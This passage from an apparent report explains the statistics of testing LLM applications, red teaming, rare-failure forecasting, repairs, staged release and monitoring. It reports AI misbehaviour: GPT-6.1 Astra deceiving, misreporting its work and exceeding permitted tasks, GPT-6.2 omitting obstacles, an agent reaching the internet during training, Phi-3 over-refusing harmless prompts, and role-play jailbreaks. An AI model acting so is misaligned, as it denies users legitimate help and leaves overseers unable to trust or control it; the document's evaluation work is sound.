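The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies the formula to the electricity supplier's assistant, assuming it answers 20,000 questions a month.

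| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong answers a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6 |

These figures are upper limits, so an assistant that passes all 200 tests may have no faults. But one that gives 250 wrong answers a month would also pass all 200 about 8 per cent of the time. Passing 30 prompts, the minimum IMDA suggests for a narrow topic, doesn't rule out an assistant that gets nearly one answer in ten wrong. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred cases, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). With 300 cases and no failures, the upper limit is about 1 per cent, or 200 wrong answers a month.

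One failure in 200 tests raises the upper limit from 1.5 to 2.35 per cent. If the supplier repairs that fault and the assistant then passes the same 200 tests, the limit does not return to 1.5 per cent, because the developers knew which case to fix. To establish a lower limit, the supplier needs to test the repaired assistant on a new sample.

The formula also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If an LLM judge accepts 40 per cent of bad answers, 200 tests with no reported failures put an upper limit of 1.5 per cent on the rate of failures the judge can detect, but the limit for all failures is 2.5 per cent.

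A clean test record alone gives little assurance that an equally long run of future tests will also be clean. If a tester starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then after n passes the chance that the next n tests will all pass is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. An assistant that has passed 200 tests therefore has roughly an even chance of passing another 200. Giving it better odds would require a good reason to trust it that comes from something other than these tests.

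### The Starter Kit's 10,000 prompts

In a footnote to its Starter Kit, IMDA states that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. This is too low by a factor of about nine. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 tests is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%

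A tester would therefore miss the fault more than a third of the time. Reaching confidence c takes ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p) tests, which is about 92,000 for 99.99 per cent confidence and about 30,000 even for 95 per cent.

IMDA refers readers to the pilot's main report for details, where the figure appears in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of Guardrails AI, who gives no calculation. He may have divided 1 by 0.0001, which gives the number of tests that produce one failure on average. At that failure rate, there is still a 37 per cent chance that this many tests would produce no failures.

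Mohiuddin and IMDA use the figure to argue that testing by volume is impractical, and the correct figure strengthens their argument. But a deployer that follows the footnote literally, runs 10,000 prompts and finds no failures will be much too confident.

Mohiuddin also suggests measuring simulated conversations by "failure density", such as one critical failure in 5,000 runs. That figure needs a margin of error too. At the 95 per cent level, one failure in 5,000 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 1,050. For a system answering 20,000 questions a month, the observed rate would mean 4 critical failures a month, but the true number could be as high as 19.

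### Variants of the same document

Testers often produce many cases from a few originals because it takes little effort. Suppose the supplier takes 50 real bills and makes 20 variants of each by changing names, amounts and wording. That makes 1,000 tests, but if the assistant misreads the layout of one bill, it will probably fail on most of that bill's variants.

The correlation between variants measures how closely their results agree. At 0, the result for one variant says nothing about the others, and at 1, all variants of a bill pass or fail together. With m variants of each bill and a correlation of ρ, the tests carry about as much information as this number of independent tests:

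total number of tests ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation is 0.5, the 1,000 tests are worth 1,000 ÷ 10.5, or about 95. If all of them pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3.1 per cent and not 0.3 per cent. (The formula strictly concerns the variance of an average, so it gives only an approximate limit when there are no failures.)

Making more variants of the same bills soon adds little information. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of variants of 50 bills would provide no more information than 100 independent tests. If the supplier instead used 100 bills with 10 variants each, the same 1,000 tests would provide as much information as about 182 independent tests. The supplier should therefore focus on finding more original bills.

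The tester can estimate the correlation by checking how often variants of the same bill fail together. But if nothing fails, the results contain no information about the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count each bill as one test, which gives 50 tests and a limit of 5.8 per cent.

A language model that writes test questions can create the same problem in a way that is harder to notice. A thousand questions generated from one instruction may look different but repeat a handful of ideas, and the tester has no list of originals that would show this.

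### Changes in the mix of data

The limit also applies only to the mix of data in the test. Suppose the assistant fails on 1 per cent of clean records and 30 per cent of messy ones. Its overall failure rate is the share of each kind multiplied by its failure rate:

| Share of messy records | Calculation | Overall failure rate | Wrong answers in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% | 2.45% | 490 |
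| 20% | 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 30% | 6.80% | 1,360 |

The assistant's wrong answers nearly triple in the second row, even though its software is unchanged. This could happen if the supplier took over a smaller company with poor records.

A random sample is also inefficient when most failures come from a small group. If 5 per cent of records are messy, a sample of 200 contains about ten of them. If three of those ten fail, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate on messy records runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the tester instead chooses 100 messy records and 30 fail, the interval narrows to about 21 to 40 per cent. Testing 100 messy and 100 clean records, then weighting the results by their shares in live use, therefore gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate from the same number of tests.

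This method also lets the supplier count messy records every month and recalculate the overall failure rate without running the tests again, as long as the failure rate within each group stays the same. The new rate will be wrong if a new kind of mess appears, because the supplier will count it as one of the old kinds.

### Success on every run

Two very different applications can get the same score if each task is run only once. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of runs and has to process a customer's request correctly eight times in a row. If the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, it will succeed all eight times in only 43 per cent of cases (0.9⁸). To succeed all eight times in 90 per cent of cases, it would have to succeed in 98.7 per cent of single runs.

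But another agent might always succeed on nine requests in ten and always fail on the rest. It would also score 90 per cent on single runs, and it would succeed eight times in a row on 90 per cent of requests. The supplier could send the failing requests to a clerk if it can recognise them, whereas with the first agent any request may fail on any run. Testers can distinguish the two agents only by running the same requests repeatedly.

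*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety tests. It reports that models with comparable scores by category can have very different failure rates when testers repeat the prompts. It estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. This estimate depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper calculates it three ways: for harmful responses alone, for harmful responses plus any failure to refuse, and for both plus gibberish.

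The paper also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Three of the four models it compared remained broadly stable, while GPT-OSS 20B failed less often at higher temperatures. A deployer therefore can't assume that lowering the temperature will make failures rarer, though it may make them easier to reproduce.

### Why a red team's hit rate is not a failure rate

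None of these calculations applies to the share of successful attempts in a red-teaming exercise, because the testers choose their inputs to cause failures. Suppose the supplier's red team makes 100 attempts, 30 of them about meters replaced mid-month. The assistant fails on 20 of those 30 and on nothing else, so 20 per cent of the attempts succeed.

If one question in 500 concerns such a meter, this fault causes wrong answers to about 0.13 per cent of all questions, or 27 a month. If the supplier is replacing all its old meters and one question in 20 concerns them, the same hit rate gives 3.3 per cent, or 667 a month. Both estimates may be too high, since the testers probably concentrated on versions of the question that had already triggered the fault.

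*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off in automated red teaming. Software that searches for severe failures shows where and how a model fails, but its prompts move away from any fixed distribution, so the results cannot be used to calculate how probable the failures are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that such a search may find a failure too rare to occur in practice, or miss a common one because it searched among the wrong kinds of prompt.

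It is equally hard to turn a search that finds no failures into a failure rate. If skilled testers make 100 attempts and the assistant withstands them all, this is good evidence about the weaknesses they looked for, but it doesn't show that the assistant will fail at most 3 per cent of the time in live use.

### Estimating the faults that remain

A red team's findings can, however, give a rough idea of how many faults it missed, if a second team tests the same application independently. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, which is half. If it also found half of all the faults that exist, its 15 findings are half of 30:

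estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture. They use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the application has 50 faults, 10 of them obvious and 40 obscure. Both teams find the 10 obvious ones. The first team also finds 10 of the obscure ones, and the second finds 5. If their searches are otherwise independent, only about one obscure fault will turn up in both. The teams then have 20 and 15 findings, with 11 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 27 faults. Together they have found 24, so the supplier would believe that about three remained when the true number was 26.

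Two teams with similar training and tools will tend to make this underestimate worse, because they overlook the same things. If the teams divide up the work, so that one tests retrieval and the other tests billing calculations, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high. If they have no findings in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. With 7 shared findings instead of 10, the estimate would be 43 faults, and with 13 it would be 23. Somebody also has to decide whether two reports describe the same fault, which can easily change the overlap by two or three. The estimate counts faults without measuring their risk, and one of the five still unfound may do more harm than the 25 already found. A small estimate is therefore a poor reason to stop testing, although a large one is a good reason to continue.

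### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed, in software for aircraft and other life-critical systems. Requirements for these systems have traditionally allowed a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined whether anyone could show that software would fail less than once in a billion hours. Some safety-critical systems had to meet that requirement, which prompted the work, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the rule of three, n hours of operation without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Meeting the requirement at that confidence therefore takes about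 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years.

The objection is that testing can't show the software is good enough, even though it may well be. Examining the software's internal structure doesn't solve this, because a model of how the parts fail needs its own evidence. For instance, two backup programs can replace one ultra-reliable program only if they rarely fail at the same time, and showing that also takes an impractical amount of testing.

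According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but also states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Few business applications need such reliability. A supplier that can tolerate one wrong bill in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests without an error, which is expensive but possible. Strictly, though, the evidence applies only to the model, instructions and documents as they were during the test, so a supplier that changes its prompts every week will never accumulate 3,000 tests of one version. To count tests of the previous version, it has to argue that the change could not have affected the failures in question.

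### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Large providers' problem is closer to the aircraft designers', because they answer so many questions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that behaviour with a probability of one in a million may occur thousands of times a day. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work for Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurs.

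Testers can measure how likely each query is to cause a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. If a tester sends the same query 1,000 times and gets one harmful answer, the query's estimated "elicitation probability" is 0.1 per cent. A small test set can therefore provide useful information even if every query looks safe when run once.

The forecast uses the highest of these probabilities. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 per cent have a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1 per cent have at least 1 in 1,000. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Making queries ten times rarer has reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the next steps are 2.25 and about 1.69, so the worst query in 100,000 should have a probability of about 10^−1.69, or 2 per cent. The method draws this line through the ten highest results,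 using a scale on which such a pattern is straight:

score = −ln(−ln p)

On this scale, the tails of many common distributions follow a pattern: as the score rises, the logarithm of the share of queries above it falls roughly in a straight line. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making them. They forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000, using two Claude models and their base versions. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating text.

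The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. On average they were wrong by a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more, although the probabilities being forecast were mostly tiny. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for safety. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

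The same data can also give the chance that at least one of n queries leads to a failure:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the queries. The chance of at least one failure can be high even when every query looks nearly harmless. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 probability of eliciting a failure, that chance is 63 per cent. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts of this chance were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

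Jones and colleagues also used the method on behaviour that an ordinary deployer could cause by accident. They gave a Claude model up to 100,000 system prompts, for work such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as gaining more power than it needed. When no system prompt in the test set made the model choose that option more than half the time, the method's forecasts of the worst result were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. The advantage is modest, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

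These results support the method for moderate extrapolation under favourable conditions. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets, and both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study changes in the kind of query. If customers send different kinds of queries next year, a forecast based on this year's queries could be wrong, as could an ordinary failure rate.

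### Later tests of the forecasts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the method can fail even without such a change. They applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the next 2,050.

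They attribute the errors to the shape of the tail. If the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, the forecast will be too low. It will also be too low if live use includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test set happens to lack. A better formula can't fix this if the model's results on common inputs are a poor guide to its results on rare ones, which is probably the usual situation with messy data. For example, testing the assistant on thousands of accounts with ordinary meter readings doesn't show how it treats a meter installed upside down.

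Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line used to forecast them. In two artificial settings, a password game and a simulated maze with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But a deployer that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way.

Other researchers estimate how often rare failures happen by producing more of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model, collects its harmful answers, and reweights each one by how likely the original model is to give it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* leaves the model unchanged but devotes more computation to partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. Their objection matters much more when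 testing an agent with access to real systems than when the failure is an offensive word.

Eshra and colleagues use a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. It estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. Suppose a tester sends 200 prompts, keeps the 20 with the worst results, generates similar prompts with results at least as bad, and again keeps the worst tenth. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent one-tenth of one-tenth of one-tenth, or one in 1,000, of the original distribution. The researchers used this method to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers. The prompts come from a mathematical procedure, not from users, and the researchers warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

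A simpler approach may be more useful for most deployers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations from an earlier deployment at OpenAI, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. Because the conversations are real, the share of bad replies is a forecast of the live failure rate, and the company can check that forecast after release. In their study of GPT-5.4, the forecasts correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, counting only types whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting the rate, and the method can't measure failures too rare to appear in the sample.

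OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulated deployment as an addition to red teaming. An electricity supplier could replay last month's questions if it has permission to use them. Williams and colleagues found agents with tools the hardest to test this way, because a faithful replay may require rebuilding outside data that have since changed. For example, if a wholesaler replayed last month's invoices against today's database, most of them would already be marked as paid.

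## Whether findings lead to safer systems

An accurate forecast of an application's failures protects nobody until someone acts on it. When a red team reports a fault, the deployer has to repair it, restrict the application or hold back the release, and a repair has to keep working on data that the testers never saw. The share of production risk that an exercise removes is therefore the product of three shares:

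risk removed = share discovered × share of that repaired × share of that for which the repair holds

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent would lose £100,000 a year if it went into service untested. The red team finds the faults behind £60,000 of those losses. The developers repair faults behind 70 per cent of the £60,000, or £42,000. The repairs prevent 80 per cent of the losses they target, or £33,600. The exercise has removed 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336, or about a third of the risk, although none of the three figures looks bad on its own. (All of them are invented.)

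Even a red team that discovered every fault would remove only 56 per cent of the risk if the other two shares stayed the same. Adding ten points to the smallest share reduces the risk most. In this example, adding ten points to discovery removes another 5.6 per cent of the risk, while adding ten points to how well repairs hold removes another 4.2 per cent.

The shares have to measure risk, not the number of faults. If the red team reports 20 faults, the developers might repair 14 of them, or 70 per cent. But if the remaining six cause 60 per cent of the discovered losses, the second share is only 40 per cent, and the exercise removes 19 per cent of the risk. This is a danger because the most harmful faults may also be the most expensive to repair.

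### What happens to a finding inside a company

Microsoft's red team leaves repairs to the product teams. This spares the testers from having to criticise their own work, but a finding has no effect until another team makes time to act on it.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China about how such testing works inside their organisations. The participants included testers inside technology companies, outside contractors, engineers who also test, and university researchers. The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

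Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding at that point means expensive rework and a late launch, and Ren and colleagues describe how managers resist such findings. One contractor's team tested weather prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors that supplied its data. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it. According to the contractor, the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. Another participant said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win.

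Other pressures reduce how much testers find. Ren and colleagues use "inertia" to mean a loss of independence that comes from working closely with developers. A tester who knows how the developers trained a model tends to look for faults where the developers expect them. In one case, a manager told testers to ignore attacks already described online because the engineers would have fixed them. That may have saved time, but the manager was assuming that the fixes had worked, which a retest should check.

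The third problem, which the study calls "mediocracy", is doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One participant received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the least compliant. A company that tests only against a list can truthfully report that it fixed every problem it found, even though it may have missed problems outside the list.

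The testers often lacked the standing to insist on fixes. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another team consisted of four part-time interns.

Ren and colleagues also state that subtler risks to vulnerable users stay hidden until after release, but their interviews provide little evidence for this. One participant cited a survey suggesting that older people who receive a false weather or disaster warning may never trust the technology again. Another, who worked on a therapy application, said that users were confused or annoyed when a standard psychological questionnaire came from a machine. Both are plausible harms that experts could overlook, but neither participant described a case where a missed test led to harm after release.

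More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and many were recruited through other participants' contacts, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. The study is also limited as evidence about testing on messy data, because Ren and colleagues excluded two people who tested AI in textile manufacturing on the grounds that they looked for substandard textiles rather than harm to users. Those two probably had more in common with the wholesaler's tester than any of the participants did. A fault that costs the company money may meet less resistance than one that embarrasses it, but the study has no evidence of this.

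### Before and after the repairs at Microsoft

The clearest published before-and-after figure comes from Microsoft's Phi-3, a family of small language models released in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle. Developers trained a model on examples of safe behaviour, measured it on benchmarks and passed the best candidates to the red team. The red team asked for harmful content, directly and with well-known tricks, and the developers used its findings to prepare training data for the next round.

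After several rounds, the models produced 75 per cent less harmful content, on average, in response to a set of the red team's prompts. This is good evidence that the repairs had some effect, but it doesn't show that production risk fell by 75 per cent. The red team wrote its prompts to cause failures, so they don't represent ordinary use. The developers had also prepared training data for the risks the red team reported, and the description of the test doesn't mention any prompts withheld from them.

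The models also refused many requests they should have answered. Microsoft tested for this with XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that a cautious model might mistake for harmful.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
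| Llama 3 (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-2 refused one harmless prompt and Phi-3-small refused 66. Phi-2 is an earlier, different model, so the repairs may not explain the whole difference. Microsoft describes a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. But Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and only a fifth as many of the harmless ones, so a deployer needn't accept excessive refusals to get a safe model.

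The repairs also left gaps. Microsoft's testers used role-play over several turns to elicit violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech from a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, in all four languages they tried.

These tests concern bare models and harmful content. The nearest equivalent for a business application is the retest of the City Developments chatbot in Singapore, which showed that the repairs had closed the gap in access control. Epic's revised sepsis model also performed better than the original, but researchers exposed the original's weakness after hospitals had adopted it, so the improvement cannot be credited to testing before release.

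### Repairs that fit only the known tests

A repair can remove every failure in the test set but few of those in live use. In the wholesaler's first test, the agent wrongly approved 64 of 200 duplicate invoices, or 32 per cent. The wholesaler then gave its developers 100 of the duplicates and withheld the other 100. The developers wrote a rule that holds any invoice with the same supplier and amount as one paid in the past 60 days.

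| Duplicates tested after the repair | Wrongly approved | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 that the developers used | 2% | 94% |
| The 100 kept back | 8% | 75% |
| The next 100 to arrive | 16% | 50% |

*Invented results. The share removed is the fall from 32 per cent, divided by 32.*

The developers wrote their rule after seeing how the first 100 duplicates differed from ordinary invoices. The duplicates kept back include a few older than 60 days. Some of the next 100 come from a supplier that has begun adding a late fee to its reminders, so the amounts no longer match. The wholesaler should use the 50 per cent figure from these new duplicates to estimate how well the repair holds. But with 5 duplicates in every 1,000 invoices, it must process about 20,000 invoices to get that figure. Until then, the duplicates kept back are its best guide.

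Developers soon learn what is in a set of retained cases if they test against it after every change. The wholesaler can avoid this by showing them only the total score, or by adding new cases each time.

Fixes for faults in handling messy data are in one respect more durable than fixes against attacks. An attacker who finds one route closed will look for another, so the risk may fall by less than the share of faults fixed suggests. A supplier who sends the same invoice twice by mistake isn't trying to get around the rule that catches duplicates, so the fix fails only if the data happen to change.

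### New faults caused by repairs

The wholesaler's new rule also holds valid invoices, because rent, subscriptions and standing orders come to the same amount every month and the rule flags them as duplicates. On the clean test set, needless holds rise from 3 to 21 of the 150 valid invoices, an increase of 12 percentage points. About 750 of every 1,000 invoices the wholesaler receives are valid, so the rule needlessly holds another 90. At ten minutes each, these take the clerks 15 hours. In return, if half of the failures have gone, the rule prevents 0.8 wrong approvals per 1,000 invoices.

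Fifteen hours of work is worth spending to prevent a duplicate payment of £50,000, but not one of £200. A rule that applied only to payments above £10,000 would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the needless holds. If the developers retested only the duplicates, they would never learn of the needless holds, so a retest has to include the cases that the agent used to get right.

The same thing happened at City Developments, where the repaired chatbot refused to explain how it had reached its answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that repairs can introduce new risks. They suggest that "purple teaming", in which attack and defence continue side by side, may work better than one round of testing followed by one round of repairs.

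### When the supplier changes the model

When a deployer uses another company's model, an update to that model can undo the deployer's repairs. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week before 29 September 2026, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). It published an update to both on 7 October. The accompanying document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), has sections on hostile prompts, planted instructions, health questions and invented facts, but these don't show whether a deployer's own repairs still work. A company that planned to test an application on the original Sol for three weeks would have had a new version to consider before it finished.

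How well a repair survives a model update depends partly on where the developers made it. If the agent misreads 04/07/2026, they could add a sentence to its instructions saying that British suppliers put the day first, but a new model may give that sentence less weight. A small program that converts every date before the model receives it would not depend on the model. Retraining can also change faults that nobody has tried to fix, as D'Amour and colleagues found with image classifiers that scored equally well on ordinary pictures.

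The wholesaler should therefore keep its test cases and run them again at every update. Its 200 invoices, each in nine versions, produce 1,800 decisions, which a program can check in the time a clerk takes to check a few dozen. If the supplier offers fixed versions of a model, the wholesaler can also stay on the old one until the new one passes. This only postpones the work, because suppliers eventually withdraw old versions.

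### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that offering red teaming as a solution to every risk comes close to security theatre, which reassures people without making them much safer. They examined six publicly reported exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and various models at the DEF CON hacking conference. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers often gave no details of their fixes, and there was no standard for reporting whether fixes had worked. Feffer and colleagues found it hard to tell whether anyone had dealt with the risks adequately.

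They also object that the term "red teaming" is vague. Exercises differed in purpose, testers, time allowed and the decisions that followed. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Of the 104 research papers surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Nobody can show that a repair has reduced failures without agreement on what counts as a failure.

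They argue that findings seldom stop a release because conflicting interests may keep a company's own testers from ever recommending blocking a product, while outsiders who would recommend it don't have the power to block it. This explanation fits the Chinese interviews.

Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and they note that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A decision to release a model doesn't prove that the test was for show, since the developer may have repaired the faults first. But an outsider can't tell a repaired model from one released unchanged.

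Bullwinkel and colleagues defend red teaming on economic grounds. They accept that no system is completely secure, and they cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that a sufficiently long prompt can draw out any reply a model has some chance of giving. The aim is therefore to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain, and rounds of testing and repair raise that cost.

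This is a reasonable answer for deliberate attacks. It doesn't carry over to messy data, because there is no attacker behind a blurred invoice to be deterred by extra expense or difficulty. For accidental failures, testing has to make them less frequent or less harmful, and a deployer can check both by counting. The complaint about vagueness is also easier to answer for accidental failures. A payment to the wrong supplier is clearly a failure, so the wholesaler can state the failure rate before the repair, the rate afterwards on new cases, and the faults it chose not to repair. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for red-teaming exercises, including who is responsible for each repair and how they will check that it works.

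### A release that tests did stop

Since that survey, at least one developer has held back a model after testing it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work.

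According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was now less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorised actions when deciding whether to release the model. Developers of an invoice agent face the same trade-off, because an agent that never gives up on a missing record may find a way to approve the invoice without it.

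In terms of the three shares, withholding a model is the most complete repair, but only while the model is withheld. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a safety report on the new model the same day, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the safety report, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also less resistant to hostile prompts, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

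The fault in reporting resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but the delay evidently did not remove the problem altogether.

This case shows that findings can change a developer's release, but it doesn't show that deployers act on findings too. OpenAI trains the model and can change it, whereas the wholesaler can only choose another model or change the software around it. It is also unclear how much the tests alone influenced the release. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time because its agents had reached outside systems, and the public accounts refer to internal testing in general, which could include scored evaluations as well as red teaming.

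### Staged release

There is a case for putting less effort into tests before release and more into releasing slowly. A staged release usually starts by running the system "in shadow". The wholesaler sends the agent a copy of every invoice and records its decisions, while the clerks still decide which ones to pay. A supervisor reviews the cases where the agent and the clerk disagree, since the clerk may be wrong. Running in shadow needs little extra labelling because the clerks have to decide anyway, and it tests the agent on every defect in the inbox, including those no tester thought of.

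Shadow running can't show how people will behave once they rely on the agent. Clerks who see it make 500 correct decisions may stop reading the invoices it passes to them. Shadow running also works less well for conversations. If the electricity supplier's assistant would have answered a customer differently from the employee, the rest of the recorded conversation doesn't show how the customer would have replied.

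In the next stage, the system handles a small, randomly chosen share of real cases. The deployer increases the share only while errors stay below a limit set in advance, and it keeps a quick way to return to the old process. This limits the harm a fault can do. Suppose the supplier's assistant has an undiscovered fault that makes 3 per cent of its answers wrong. With 20,000 questions a month, a full release would produce 600 wrong answers in the first month, while a release to 1 per cent of customers would produce 6.

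A small stage also reveals less. A fault that affects one question in 1,000 has only an 18 per cent chance of appearing among the 200 questions of the 1 per cent stage, and an 86 per cent chance among the 2,000 questions of the 10 per cent stage. In shadow, with all 20,000 questions, the fault would appear about 20 times a month and harm nobody, provided someone noticed it. A deployer should therefore decide when to move to the next stage by the number of cases it has checked, not the number of weeks without a complaint.

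### Live monitoring

Monitoring continues the same checks after full release. Error messages and sudden changes in volume reveal faults that stop the system from working. To find wrong answers that look normal, people must check a random sample of answers.

Suppose a software update after release raises the agent's error rate from 1 to 5 per cent. No test before release could have caught this fault, because it didn't exist yet. If the clerks check 100 of the agent's decisions each week and the wholesaler investigates whenever they find four or more errors, it has a 74 per cent chance of noticing the rise in the first week and a 93 per cent chance of noticing it within two. If the error rate had stayed at 1 per cent, the clerks would find four or more errors in about 2 per cent of weeks.

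Stopping a fault can also take longer than detecting it. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot during a training run. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run ended about two and a half hours later. With the same delay, a deployed invoice agent that approves one payment a minute would approve about 150 more payments after the alert, so the alarm for a payment system should stop the agent automatically.

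Even that would be too slow for an action that nobody can undo, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Monitoring works best on small errors that repeat, like a wrong tariff on a bill, because the company can correct the first few hundred and prevent the rest. Where a single error would be disastrous, the deployer has to prevent it before release by testing for it and limiting what the system can do.

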